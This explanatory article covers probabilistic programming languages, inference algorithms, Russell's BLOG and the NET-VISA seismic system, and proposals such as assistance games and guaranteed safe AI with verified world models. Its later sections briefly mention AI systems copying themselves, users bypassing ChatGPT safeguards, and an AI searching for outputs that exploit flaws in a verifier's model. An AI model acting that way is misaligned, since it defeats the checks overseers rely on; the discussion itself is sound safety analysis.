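# Probabilistic programming and its proposed role in building safer AI systems

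## How a probabilistic program states a model and answers questions

Probabilistic programming is a way of doing statistics by writing computer programs. The programmer describes how part of the world might produce data, with a random choice wherever something is uncertain, and then adds the observed data. A general algorithm works out how probable the unobserved parts are. A probabilistic programming language (PPL) is a language for writing such programs, together with the algorithms that answer questions about them. Scientists use PPLs to model epidemics, drug doses, particle collisions and human reasoning. Some AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, also see PPLs as a possible foundation for AI systems that people could inspect and check.

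Probabilistic programming developed in several fields at once. By the mid-1990s, statisticians had BUGS, a language for a restricted class of models. In AI, Russell and his co-authors published a language named BLOG in 2005, and a group at MIT followed with Church in 2008. The textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) compares the field with deep learning, which took off once software could compute gradients automatically. Each new probabilistic model used to need a new hand-written algorithm, and probabilistic programming languages (PPLs) are meant to automate the writing of that algorithm.

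### Three dice

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with a few extra operations. `sample` draws a random value from a distribution, `observe` fixes a quantity to its observed value, and `query` specifies the quantity the user wants to know about. The names vary between languages, but the operations are much the same.

Suppose someone rolls three fair dice and reports only that they sum to 13. How likely is it that the second die shows an even number? The science writer Hayes (2015), in *Programs and Probability*, works through a family of such puzzles in Church, and in his notation this one looks as follows:

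```scheme
(define (roll-die) (uniform-draw '(1 2 3 4 5 6)))

(rejection-query
  (define r (roll-die))
  (define g (roll-die))
  (define b (roll-die))
  (even? g)                        ; the question
  (condition (= (+ r g b) 13)))    ; the observation
```

The calls to `roll-die` do the sampling, and `condition` has the same role as `observe`. Three dice can land in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways, so this puzzle is small enough to solve by counting. If the second die shows *k*, the other two must sum to 13 − *k*, and for every *k* from 1 to 6 there are exactly *k* ways to do that. So 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 rolls fit the report. The second die is even in 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 of them, so the answer is 12/21, or 4/7.

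Statisticians call the probability of an even second die before the observation (1/2) the prior, and the probability after it (4/7) the posterior. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observation under the whole model, averaged over everything unobserved, which here is 21/216, or about 0.097. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the prior (1/2) times the probability of a 13 when the second die is even (12/108), divided by the marginal likelihood (21/216), which gives 4/7. A 13 would have a different marginal likelihood under a rival model with loaded dice, and statisticians compare marginal likelihoods to decide which model the data support.

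This works for programs in general because each run has a trace, the record of every random choice in that run. A trace's probability is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so the trace "3, 4, 6" of the dice program has probability 1/216. The program therefore describes a probability distribution over traces. The observation rules out the traces that contradict it, and the query adds up the probability of those that remain. A noisy measurement rules out few traces entirely, and instead weights each one by how well it predicts the reading.

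Traces of the same program can differ in length. A program that rolls a die and then flips that many coins makes between two and seven random choices, while the traces of a program that flips a coin until it lands heads have no maximum length. No finite diagram of variables can represent the second program, as van de Meent and colleagues explain, so inference for a fully general language has to work by running the program.

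Because the model and the question are separate, one model can answer many questions. The *Tutorial* on probabilistic programming from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) uses a model of tug-of-war matches. The lecturer first asks how strong a player is, then changes only the query line to ask whether the same player was trying hard in the first game. In both cases, the model's answers correlate well with people's judgements.

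### Guessing and checking

Counting every case is hopeless for most models. The simplest alternative is rejection sampling: run the program, check whether the outcome matches the observation, keep the run if it does and throw it away if it does not. Among the runs that survive, the share with an even second die approaches 4/7. In their paper on Church, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012), *Church*, define the whole `query` operation this way in a few lines of Church itself. (The paper first appeared in 2008.)

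Each surviving run is an exact draw from the posterior, and the only drawback is the computation spent on runs that are discarded. With the dice, 21 runs in 216 survive, about one in ten. If the observation is instead a particular sequence of twenty fair coin flips, a run matches with probability 1/2²⁰, so the computer discards about a million runs for each one it keeps. Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, applies the method to a poll of 100 voters that splits 51 to 49. If every vote share was equally likely beforehand, the leading candidate's chance of winning is 0.58. About one run in a hundred reproduces the count of 51, so the method is practical here, but almost no run would match a measurement with many decimal places.

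Likelihood weighting wastes fewer runs. The program samples its unobserved choices as before, but at each observation it multiplies the run's weight by the probability of the observed value. In the dice example, the program rolls only the first two dice and then observes that the third shows whatever number brings the total to 13. For 21 of the 36 possible pairs, that number lies between 1 and 6, and the run gets a weight of 1/6. Runs with the other pairs get a weight of zero. More than half of the runs now contribute to the answer, which is still 4/7, and the average weight is 21/36 × 1/6 = 21/216, the marginal likelihood. Rewriting the model in an equivalent form reduced the computation needed by a factor of about six. This is typical of the field and counts somewhat against the hope that users need not think about inference. Weighting also still depends on lucky guesses, and Van de Meent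 and colleagues note that the frequency of good guesses falls exponentially with the number of random choices.

### Algorithms that learn from earlier guesses

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a trace that fits the observations and repeatedly proposes random changes to it. In the version that most general PPLs offer, each step picks one random choice in the current trace, draws a new value for it, and reruns the program with all the other values held fixed where possible. If the new value sends the program down a different branch, the algorithm samples any extra choices that branch needs. It then computes *W*, the probability of the observations and of the choices whose values stayed fixed under the old trace, and *W′*, their probability under the new trace. It moves to the new trace with probability min(1, *W′*/*W*); otherwise it stays at the old trace and counts it again. The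 formula needs a correction when the two traces differ in length. In the long run, the algorithm visits each trace in proportion to its posterior probability.

Hayes follows such a walk on three dice, at least two of which must be equal: 223, 323, 323, 343, 443, 444. The repeated 323 marks a rejected move. The method only requires that we can run the model and score its random choices and observations, so it applies to nearly any program. But it fails on the puzzle above. If three dice sum to 13 and one of them changes, they no longer sum to 13, so the walk rejects every real change and never leaves its starting point. Hayes suggests an equality test that sometimes accepts a near miss, which gets the walk moving but means it answers a slightly different question.

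The same difficulty arises in problems without dice. Van de Meent and colleagues give the example of two unknown numbers, each with a standard normal (bell-curve) prior, whose sum is measured as 2.0 with an error of 0.01. Many pairs fit, from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but a walk that changes one number at a time can move only in tiny steps, because the sum must stay close to 2.0.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a form of MCMC that changes all the numbers together. It treats the negative logarithm of a trace's probability as the height of a landscape, so probable traces lie in the valleys. The algorithm places an imaginary marble at the current trace, gives it a random push, and uses the slope to simulate its roll for a while. The marble's final position is the proposed new trace. An accept-or-reject test corrects for numerical error in the simulation. In the two-number example, the pairs that fit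 form a long, narrow valley, and the marble can roll along it.

HMC relies on slopes, so the unobserved quantities must be continuous and the probability must vary smoothly with them. It cannot sample a die roll directly, because there is no slope between a 3 and a 4. An `if` statement that depends on an unobserved number can also make the probability jump suddenly, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. A programmer can sometimes remove a discrete choice by summing over its options by hand. Where HMC applies, it is much faster than a random walk. *Accelerating MCMC algorithms*, a 2018 review, illustrates the gain with a test on 250 highly correlated variables, in which HMC and two older samplers had similar computing budgets.

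Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps a population of partial runs, or particles. It advances them all to the next observation, weights each by how well it predicted that observation, and then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping most of those with low weights. In the example of twenty coin flips, about half of the particles fail at each flip and copies of the other half replace them, so a population of 1,000 almost certainly reaches the end. A thousand runs of rejection sampling would almost certainly yield no accepted samples. SMC needs the model's observations to come one after another, at points that every run reaches. It loses its advantage if the program checks all twenty flips only at the end.

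Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The user or the system picks a family of simple distributions with adjustable parameters, and the algorithm tunes the parameters to bring the chosen distribution as close as possible to the posterior. It cannot measure that distance directly because it does not know the posterior, so it estimates the evidence lower bound, which equals the logarithm of the marginal likelihood minus the distance, and uses gradients to increase it. Van de Meent and colleagues estimate that the most general version may need a million samples or more to give good results. Models that let gradients flow through the random draws often need only one sample per step, which makes the method practical for large data sets.

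All these methods are said to converge, but the word means different things for different methods. For MCMC, it means that averages over the walk approach the true posterior averages as the number of steps goes to infinity, if the walk can get from any possible trace to any other. The walk on dice that must sum to 13 breaks that condition. The walk on two numbers satisfies it, but after an hour it may still have covered only one end of the valley. For SMC, convergence happens as the number of particles goes to infinity. Variational inference at best settles on the closest member of the chosen family, and more computation brings it no closer to the posterior. The gap can be large. If the family treats the two numbers as independent bell curves, the best fit puts the uncertainty in each at about 0.01, when the true figure is about 0.7.

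### Four languages

Designers of PPLs must choose how much freedom to give the modeller and how much to reserve for the algorithm. Church is an extreme case of favouring the modeller. It builds on the part of Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, in which programs never overwrite a stored value, and any Church program can be a model as long as it halts with probability one. Queries can contain other queries, so a program can represent one agent reasoning about another. This freedom reduces efficiency. Goodman and colleagues wrote that their implementation was "not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning applications", and *Venture* (2014), the paper on a successor language, describes Church as making the most extreme trade of efficiency for expressiveness. Church now influences the field mostly through its descendants, which include Anglican, WebPPL and Turing according to *Affine Monads and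 Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022).

Stan, released in 2012, restricts the models users can write to make inference fast. The unobserved quantities must be continuous and their number fixed in advance, so the dice program would need rewriting before Stan could run it. These restrictions let Stan use a self-tuning form of HMC. Margossian, Zhang and Gillespie (2022), in *Flexible and efficient Bayesian pharmacometrics modeling using Stan and Torsten, Part I*, use Stan to model how drugs move through the body. They say one of its strengths is its many diagnostics, which help a modeller judge whether the inference is reliable. Such diagnostics can expose a walk that has got stuck, but they can miss a region that no walk has visited. Stan is still in active development, and version 2.40 was released in September 2026.

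*Pyro* (Bingham, 2018) describes a language designed to combine probabilistic programs with deep learning. The language runs on Python and PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and relies mainly on variational inference. A user writes a model and a "guide", a second program that defines the family of approximate posteriors. Either may contain neural networks. In the paper's example, a network in the model turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image, and a network in the guide takes an image and estimates the hidden numbers. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2018), a comparative study, credits this design with narrowing the gap between the two fields but warns that the stacked layers of software can complicate the code.

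Gen, also from MIT, lets users program the inference as well as the model. *Gen* (Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues, 2018) presents this as a way to combine flexibility and speed, and Venture had offered something similar before. The stuck dice show why it might help. Someone who understands the puzzle can supply a move that raises one die by a point and lowers another, and the walk then reaches all 21 rolls. The drawback is that the user has to understand inference again, which PPLs were supposed to make unnecessary. A core group of researchers and engineers maintains Gen.jl, the Julia version, with outside contributors.

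### Named variables and trained weights

Reading the distorted text in a website's Captcha test shows how this style of modelling differs from deep learning. The usual neural approach is to collect many Captchas, label them by hand, and train a network to turn an image into a string. The probabilistic approach, as van de Meent and colleagues describe it, is to write a program that generates Captchas by adding distortion and noise to a random string, and then to condition it on the image, which gives a distribution over strings. For one smudged image, the distribution was split between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY" because the noise had made the fourth character unreadable.

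In the generating program, the string and the amount of noise are named variables. The assumption that all letters are equally common is written on a particular line, where a critic can find, dispute and change it. A trained network may well depend on similar assumptions, but they are implicit in its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single weight stands for "the fourth character" or "the noise". To find out which assumptions about letters the network depends on, a researcher has to test it on many inputs or try to decode its internals. Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, traces the explicit approach to the early days of AI and the ideal of a system that reasons over "explicitly represented knowledge with a general inference engine".

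The distinction between the two is not always clear. In a Pyro model that contains a neural network, the hidden numbers have a name and a stated prior, but their meaning depends on the network's weights. A name is also only the programmer's label, and a variable called `rain` follows the code whether or not the code matches real weather. An explicit program still lists what the model assumes to exist and how each thing depends on the others, in a form readers can compare with the world.

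## Stuart Russell's case: from BLOG to AI that is safe by construction

To write an explicit model, a programmer has to list the things that exist, but often nobody knows what they are. A radar operator, for example, sees blips and wants to know how many aircraft caused them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has worked on this problem for more than two decades. This work led him first to a language for describing uncertain worlds, and later to an argument about how to build safe AI.

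### Logic, probability and unknown objects

In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Russell starts from two traditions in AI. Classical AI used first-order logic, which describes objects and the relations between them. Its great advantage is brevity, because one rule can cover every object of a kind. Russell estimates that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic but about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which needs a separate statement for each piece, square and move. A machine can also learn a shorter description from less data.

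The other tradition used probability, especially Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. They handle uncertainty well, but the modeller has to fix the set of variables in advance. Someone modelling burglar alarms on a street, for example, has to add new variables for every house. Russell concludes that AI needs both traditions, because "the world is uncertain and it has things in it".

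Early attempts to combine logic and probability attached probabilities to logical sentences. Each sentence rules out some probability distributions, but it is hard to write a set of sentences that leaves exactly one. A Bayesian network always defines exactly one, because it specifies how to generate a world one variable at a time. Russell and others kept this method and added logical variables, so that one line could cover all houses.

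That still leaves open which houses exist. Suppose a database records Bill as the father of William and of Junior, and we ask how many children Bill has. Ordinary databases assume that different names refer to different people and that everyone has a name, so the answer is two. In first-order logic, William and Junior might be the same person, and Bill might have other children who aren't mentioned, so the answer is one or more. An open-universe probability model assigns a probability to each of these possibilities.

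In 2002 the citation index CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, because it treated varying and often misspelt citations of the same book as separate books. Russell and his colleagues built a model in which unknown researchers write unknown papers, and other people cite those papers with mistakes. Its error rate on four standard test sets was a third to a half of CiteSeer's.

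### How BLOG generates a world

BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, is a language for open-universe models. It has number statements, which give the probabilities for how many objects of a type exist, and dependency statements, which say how an object's properties depend on other properties. Russell's main example concerns burglar alarms in a place that may have earthquakes. In slightly simplified notation:

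```
#Region                  ~ UniformInt(1, 3)
#House(FaultRegion = r)  ~ UniformInt(0, 4)
Earthquake(r)            ~ Bernoulli(0.002)
Burglary(h)              ~ Bernoulli(0.003)
Alarm(h)                 ~ Table(Burglary(h), Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)))
```

The first two lines are number statements, which allow one to three geological fault regions and zero to four houses in each. The remaining lines are dependency statements, and the last one makes a house's alarm depend on whether the house is burgled and whether there is an earthquake in its region.

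To generate a world, the computer first draws the number of regions. In this example, it draws two, which has probability 1/3. Neither region has an earthquake (probability 0.998 each), and each has one house (1/5 each). The first house has no burglary (0.997) and the second has one (0.003). The product so far is 1/3 × 0.998² × 0.2² × 0.997 × 0.003, or about 0.00004. The computer then completes the world by drawing whether each alarm sounds, and multiplies the product by the probabilities of those two outcomes.

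These five lines cover 317,680,374 possible worlds, the figure Russell gives. A house can be in four states, since it may or may not have a burglary and its alarm may or may not sound. A region with *h* houses therefore has 2 × 4^*h* states, where the 2 stands for earthquake or no earthquake. A region can have zero to four houses, which gives 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 states. There can be one, two or three regions, so the total is 682 + 682² + 682³.

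BLOG labels each object with its origin, such as "the third house in region 2", so that only one sequence of draws leads to any given world. Without the labels, the computer would have to find every sequence that leads to a world and add up the probabilities. Someone who hears several alarms can then ask how many fault regions there are, or whether two of the houses share one. The answer comes from an MCMC walk that adds and removes objects as well as changing their properties.

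### Listening for nuclear tests

The best-known application of these ideas is NET-VISA, which looks for nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors, including about 120 seismic stations. They report thousands of detections a day, as many as 90% of them false. Software has to work out how many events there were, where they happened, and which detections came from each one. Analysts then correct the result by hand.

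*NET-VISA*, by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, describes a model of the whole process, from the seismic event to the station's reading. Events occur at random, about 4.6 times an hour. The model draws 99.9% of their locations from the historical pattern of earthquakes and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the Earth, which allows for an explosion where earthquakes are rare. Each extra unit of magnitude makes events ten times rarer. An event can send out 14 types of wave, and a station's chance of detecting each one depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The model also includes false detections from noise, and repeat detections in the tail of an earlier wave. If it left out the repeats, the software would infer extra events to explain them.

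Because the model predicts which stations should detect an event, a station's failure to detect one is also evidence. A hypothesized large earthquake becomes less probable if a working station next to it detected nothing. The older methods located events using only the stations that had detected them.

In 2009 the UN's automated bulletin missed 27.4% (roughly 7,500) of the 27,294 events between magnitude 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1% (roughly 3,000). On a separate week of test data, Arora and colleagues found a similar reduction in missed events with no increase in false ones. They used the analysts' final list as the truth, which probably understates NET-VISA's performance, since regional networks confirmed some events that the analysts had missed.

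NET-VISA is weaker evidence for general-purpose inference. Russell (2022) recalls in *If We Succeed* that it began as a probabilistic program that took only a few minutes to write. But the working system looks for the single most probable set of events, using a search designed for this one problem. The search begins by treating every detection as noise or a repeat. A "birth" move proposes events that could explain some detections, other moves adjust the events and reassign detections, and a "death" move deletes any event that makes the overall explanation less probable. Such a search can settle on a good explanation and miss a better one. The program that NET-VISA outperformed was a hand-tuned one from the 1990s, so the comparison shows nothing about neural networks.

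The explicit model did help people question the system. Some asked whether NET-VISA might overlook a test in a place with no history of earthquakes, because the model treats events there as unlikely. The engineers could look up how much the location counted against an event. For North Korea's test in February 2013, it lowered the score by 12.7 on a logarithmic scale, leaving a total of 821.5. Arora, Arora and colleagues later tried treating all locations as equally likely. The system then found more of the events on the analysts' lists, but also reported many spurious ones.

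Adoption has been slow. In 2015 Russell wrote that the CTBTO intended to deploy NET-VISA as soon as possible. Since January 2018 its analysts have used the system, but only as a source of extra events to check after they finish the older program's list. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events in the analysts' reviewed bulletin, and the older program found 70%. More than half of the events each program reported had no match in that bulletin. In 2025 a CTBTO working group accepted a plan to make NET-VISA's list the analysts' starting point, according to the annual report by CTBTO (2026).

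The approved version of NET-VISA learns its parameters from about ten years of data, whereas the earlier version used a few months. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) propose this change in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* because experts feared that an error in the weekly retraining could disrupt operations. In their test on two months of events, the share that NET-VISA found rose slightly, from 0.770 to 0.780.

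### The dispute with Domingos and colleagues

Other researchers had been combining logic and probability for twenty years, and some thought Russell's review had slighted their work. Pedro Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik published a letter in reply, complaining that he had never mentioned statistical relational learning, a field devoted to learning such combined models from data. They objected that he had called IBAL the first significant PPL, when Sato's PRISM and Poole's Independent Choice Logic were much older. They also rejected his claims that general inference was still too slow and that little was known about practical ways to learn a model's structure, writing that many efficient algorithms existed for both.

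Russell replied that a standard book on statistical relational learning has 13 chapters on languages and systems, and his review had referred to 10 of them. He had also discussed PRISM and Poole's language, but as ways of defining probabilities over logical worlds, whereas IBAL defines them over a program's traces. He answered that the letter's claims about efficiency would be excellent news, because the general problem includes the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since an algorithm can work well on many useful models and still fail on the hardest ones a language allows.

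They also disagreed about Markov logic, which attaches a weight to each logical formula. Russell had written that adding irrelevant objects can change its predictions. For example, suppose the rule is "if there is an epidemic, this person is sick", and a world's weight triples for each person who satisfies it. If there is an epidemic, a stranger about whom nothing is known contributes 3 (sick) plus 1 (well), which makes 4. If there is no epidemic, the stranger satisfies the rule either way and contributes 3 + 3 = 6. Each added stranger therefore multiplies the odds of an epidemic by 4/6, so ten strangers lower its probability from 50% to below 2%. In BLOG, the probabilities of "sick" and "well" sum to 1 whether or not there is an epidemic, so adding strangers makes no difference.

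Domingos and his co-signatories called Russell's criticism incorrect, because Markov logic can express any first-order Bayesian network. That is a fair point about what the language can represent, and a careful modeller can use it to avoid the problem, but the simplest way of writing the rule still has the problem. Russell's reply did not return to the subject.

### Two separate safety proposals

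Up to this point, Russell had presented combining logic and probability as an advance for AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Norvig, does the same. Its fourth edition has a chapter on probabilistic programming, which covers open-universe models as a way to reason under uncertainty.

His 2019 book *Human Compatible* makes a different safety proposal. Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. People cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable machine may achieve the stated objective in a way they would hate. He proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Researchers study this arrangement as an assistance game, in which the players include at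 least one human and one machine.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot is considering an action that its owner would value at either +10 or −8, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth +1 on average. If the robot first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner knows which case applies, the owner allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The average is then (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so waiting is better. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain which case applies, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes.

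Support for assistance games is not automatically support for probabilistic programming, or vice versa. Assistance games concern what a machine should try to achieve, while probabilistic programming is a way to represent what it knows. A robot could combine them by storing its uncertainty about human preferences in a probabilistic program. But the machine in an assistance game could also be a neural network, and a readable probabilistic program could serve a fixed and harmful objective.

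The link between probabilistic programming and safety is clearest in Russell's AI2050 fellowship, which the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences awarded him in 2022. The fellowship's project page, *Stuart Russell*, describes probabilistic programming as a route to general-purpose AI that is "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe". Part of the argument is about capability. An AI would have to know physics to invent a gravitational-wave observatory, because it could not learn the design from billions of earlier ones. In *Community Perspective*, a 2023 Schmidt Sciences interview, Russell says people can rigorously understand how a well-founded system works, "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do".

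The fellowship's listed output is more varied than this plan. Of the five papers on the project page, one is about probabilistic programming, and it extends SMC by using probabilistic programs to generate the new guesses. Another presents a neural method trained to write programs. Two others concern reinforcement learning and coordination between agents, and the last examines a chess-playing neural network for evidence that it considers future moves. Russell hopes well-founded AI will make this kind of after-the-fact analysis of trained networks unnecessary. The list stops in 2024 and may be incomplete, but it gives little sign of a general-purpose system built from probabilistic programs.

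### Safe by construction

In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because he thinks it treats AI as something that simply arrives, like an alien spaceship, and leaves researchers to make it harmless afterwards. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, as engineers do with aircraft and nuclear power plants, by combining parts they understand in ways they understand so that they can analyse the whole. Russell calls this well-founded AI and gives probabilistic programming as an example of a suitable technology. He presents it as a complement to assistance games.

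Russell also argues that regulators should require AI developers to prove that their systems will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. AI companies resist rules that require high-confidence statements about safety because, they say, nobody can make such statements about their systems. Russell answers that the companies chose the technology. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, and he thinks the regulator should refuse to certify the birds if they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean.

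The comparison with aircraft has a weakness. Engineers can certify an aircraft partly because they have good theories of air and metal, but a general-purpose AI would also need a model of people, institutions and other software, for which no comparable theory exists. Even NET-VISA, which draws on a century of seismology, assumes that events occur independently, which aftershocks plainly violate, as Arora and colleagues point out. Explicit models make such errors easier to find but do not prevent them. The guaranteed safe AI proposal, which Russell co-signed, faces the same difficulty.

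### Were language models a detour?

Russell also expected explicit models to perform better than deep learning. In his 2022 essay, he predicted that within a decade AI would swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems based on logic and probability, with neural networks connecting them to raw data. He argued that deep learning needed far more data than people do and often failed outside its training conditions. In the 2024 talk, he said that large language models "may be a detour on the route to AGI", meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's, and that making them larger was not the answer. According to Russell, his co-author Norvig disagrees and thinks the basic template for AGI already exists, just as the Wright brothers had the basic template for an aeroplane.

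So far, events have favoured Norvig. By late 2026, systems built on language models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Some of this mathematical work resembles another idea from Russell's talk, the "formal oracle", an AI restricted to choosing mathematically valid steps. When a separate program checks a proof, nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it, although the model still found the proof.

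Russell has not changed his mind. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he says "We may have reached pretty much the plateau," a claim that is hard to reconcile with the progress of 2026. In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he argued that language models are reaching their limits and that newer reasoning models therefore combine them with classical algorithms that systematically explore many possibilities. If so, the field would be moving part of the way towards his modular design. But in the reasoning models whose developers have published their methods, much of the gain comes from training the network to write out longer chains of reasoning, so most of the extra work happens inside the network, where it is no easier to analyse.

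The record since 2022 therefore counts against the claim that AI needs explicit models to become highly capable, but Russell's safety argument does not rest on that claim. If nobody can make high-confidence statements about large neural networks, the problem becomes more urgent as the networks become more capable. It also becomes harder to persuade companies to switch, because a well-founded system would have to compete with networks that can already do the same tasks.

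## Probabilistic programs as world models in guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose placing an explicit model between a neural network and the world. Developers could keep using a powerful network that nobody understands, so guaranteed safe AI, unlike Russell's well-founded AI, would not have to compete with neural networks. They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

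### A gate between the AI and the world

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of quantities in the world model. When the AI proposes an output, such as a plan or a piece of code, the verifier tries to show that the output meets the specification according to the world model. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate that other people can check, and the output goes ahead. Afterwards, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and can hand control to a simpler backup system.

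Suppose an AI proposes a week's schedule for opening a dam's gates. The world model is a short probabilistic program that draws each day's weather, with a 1% chance of very heavy rain, and calculates the water level. Under this schedule, three days of very heavy rain in a row would cause a flood. The specification allows at most a 10 in a million chance of a flood. The verifier adds up the probabilities of all the weeks with three such days in a row, gets about 5 in a million, and approves the schedule.

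But the program draws each day's rain independently, and real storms can last for days. If 1% of days still have very heavy rain, but half of those days are followed by another, the probability of a flood is about 7.5 in a thousand, roughly 1,500 times the proven figure. The model is false, even though people can read it and the schedule is safe relative to it.

The main benefit of using a probabilistic program as a world model is readability. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a readable world model to be easier to build than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than the strategy of a strong player. The program also gives the verifier something definite to prove, because it defines exactly one probability distribution. In a very expressive language, though, proofs can be hard or impossible to find.

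It does much less to make the model accurate. Rainfall records could show that an alternative program with longer storms fits better, but only if someone writes that program and the records contain enough storms to tell the two apart.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI and its training data. |
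| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

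"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places hand-written models at level 4 or 5, and gives aircraft controllers, epidemic simulators and particle physics as examples of their use. It describes probabilistic programs as a promising way to write such models. The placement is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions of the levels, because nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics. A well-audited simulator seems to belong at level 3.

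Probabilistic programs written by AI rank at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that such programs will be needed for systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems, because people may be unable to model these accurately enough by hand. A single system can combine models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of society.

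### Estimates and proven bounds

The paper also ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. It places probabilistic inference that converges with unlimited computation at level 6 and sets level 8 as the minimum for strong guarantees. Most inference algorithms in PPLs therefore fall below that minimum.

In the dam example, if the computer simulates 10,000 weeks, there is a 95% chance that none of them contains a flood, and it will then estimate the risk as zero. The user can't tell from convergence when to stop. If the runs are independent, 10,000 weeks without a flood give 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3 in 10,000, but that is still 30 times the limit in the specification.

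The difficulty grows when the program has to take observations into account. The samples then usually come from MCMC or SMC, which may miss a whole region of dangerous possibilities. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, accepts this limitation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) states that an estimate from such samples becomes more trustworthy with more computation, but that nobody can rely on its value at any given moment.

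A verifier needs a sound bound, a figure that the true probability under the model cannot exceed, so it has to account for every trace. The dam program has only 2⁷ = 128 patterns of very heavy and other days, so a computer can check them all. For a program that flips a fair coin until it lands heads, the verifier can check the traces with up to 20 flips and count the rest as failures. The unchecked traces have a total probability of 1/2²⁰, so they add less than one in a million to the bound.

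Observations also weaken this bound. If an observation had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same unchecked traces could make up as much as a thousandth of the posterior. A model with hundreds of continuous quantities also has far too many traces to check one at a time, so the verifier has to check whole sets at once.

### How errors in the model add up

The paper uses a short calculation to account for errors in the model. Suppose the verifier has proved that a system meets its specification for *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the system actually meets its specification is then at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.37 if ε is 0.001, and 0.999 if ε is 0.000001. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. Over a day, the bound for the smaller ε falls to about 0.92.

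These figures are minimums, because many errors in a model do no harm. The proof does not supply ε, and to be 95% confident from testing alone that it is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent steps without an error. The limit on ε must also hold in the situations that the AI's own choices create. An AI that searches hard for outputs the verifier will accept may find some that exploit mistakes in the model, even if such mistakes are rare in normal use. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar worry about safety specifications.

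They suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that a backup controller could still rescue the system after the next step or two. Both ideas make the proofs easier, but errors still accumulate, since ten proofs of 100 steps carry the same total risk of model error as one proof of 1,000 steps. The risk falls only if monitoring catches errors in time or engineers improve the model along the way.

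### Is the world too complex?

The best-known critique, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), points out that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state, which nobody can measure in enough detail.

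Dickson also says that advocates mostly promise zero failure rates. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal does not depend on this, because a specification can allow harm with some small probability. Ammann's main reply is that a model can be vague as long as it is sound, meaning it never rules out something that could happen. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still support a proof.

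For viruses, Ammann suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting any virus that might get in. This would take far less computation than simulating a body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The model can be vague about details, but it is sound only if there is no other route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another route, which is to insert a dangerous sequence into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

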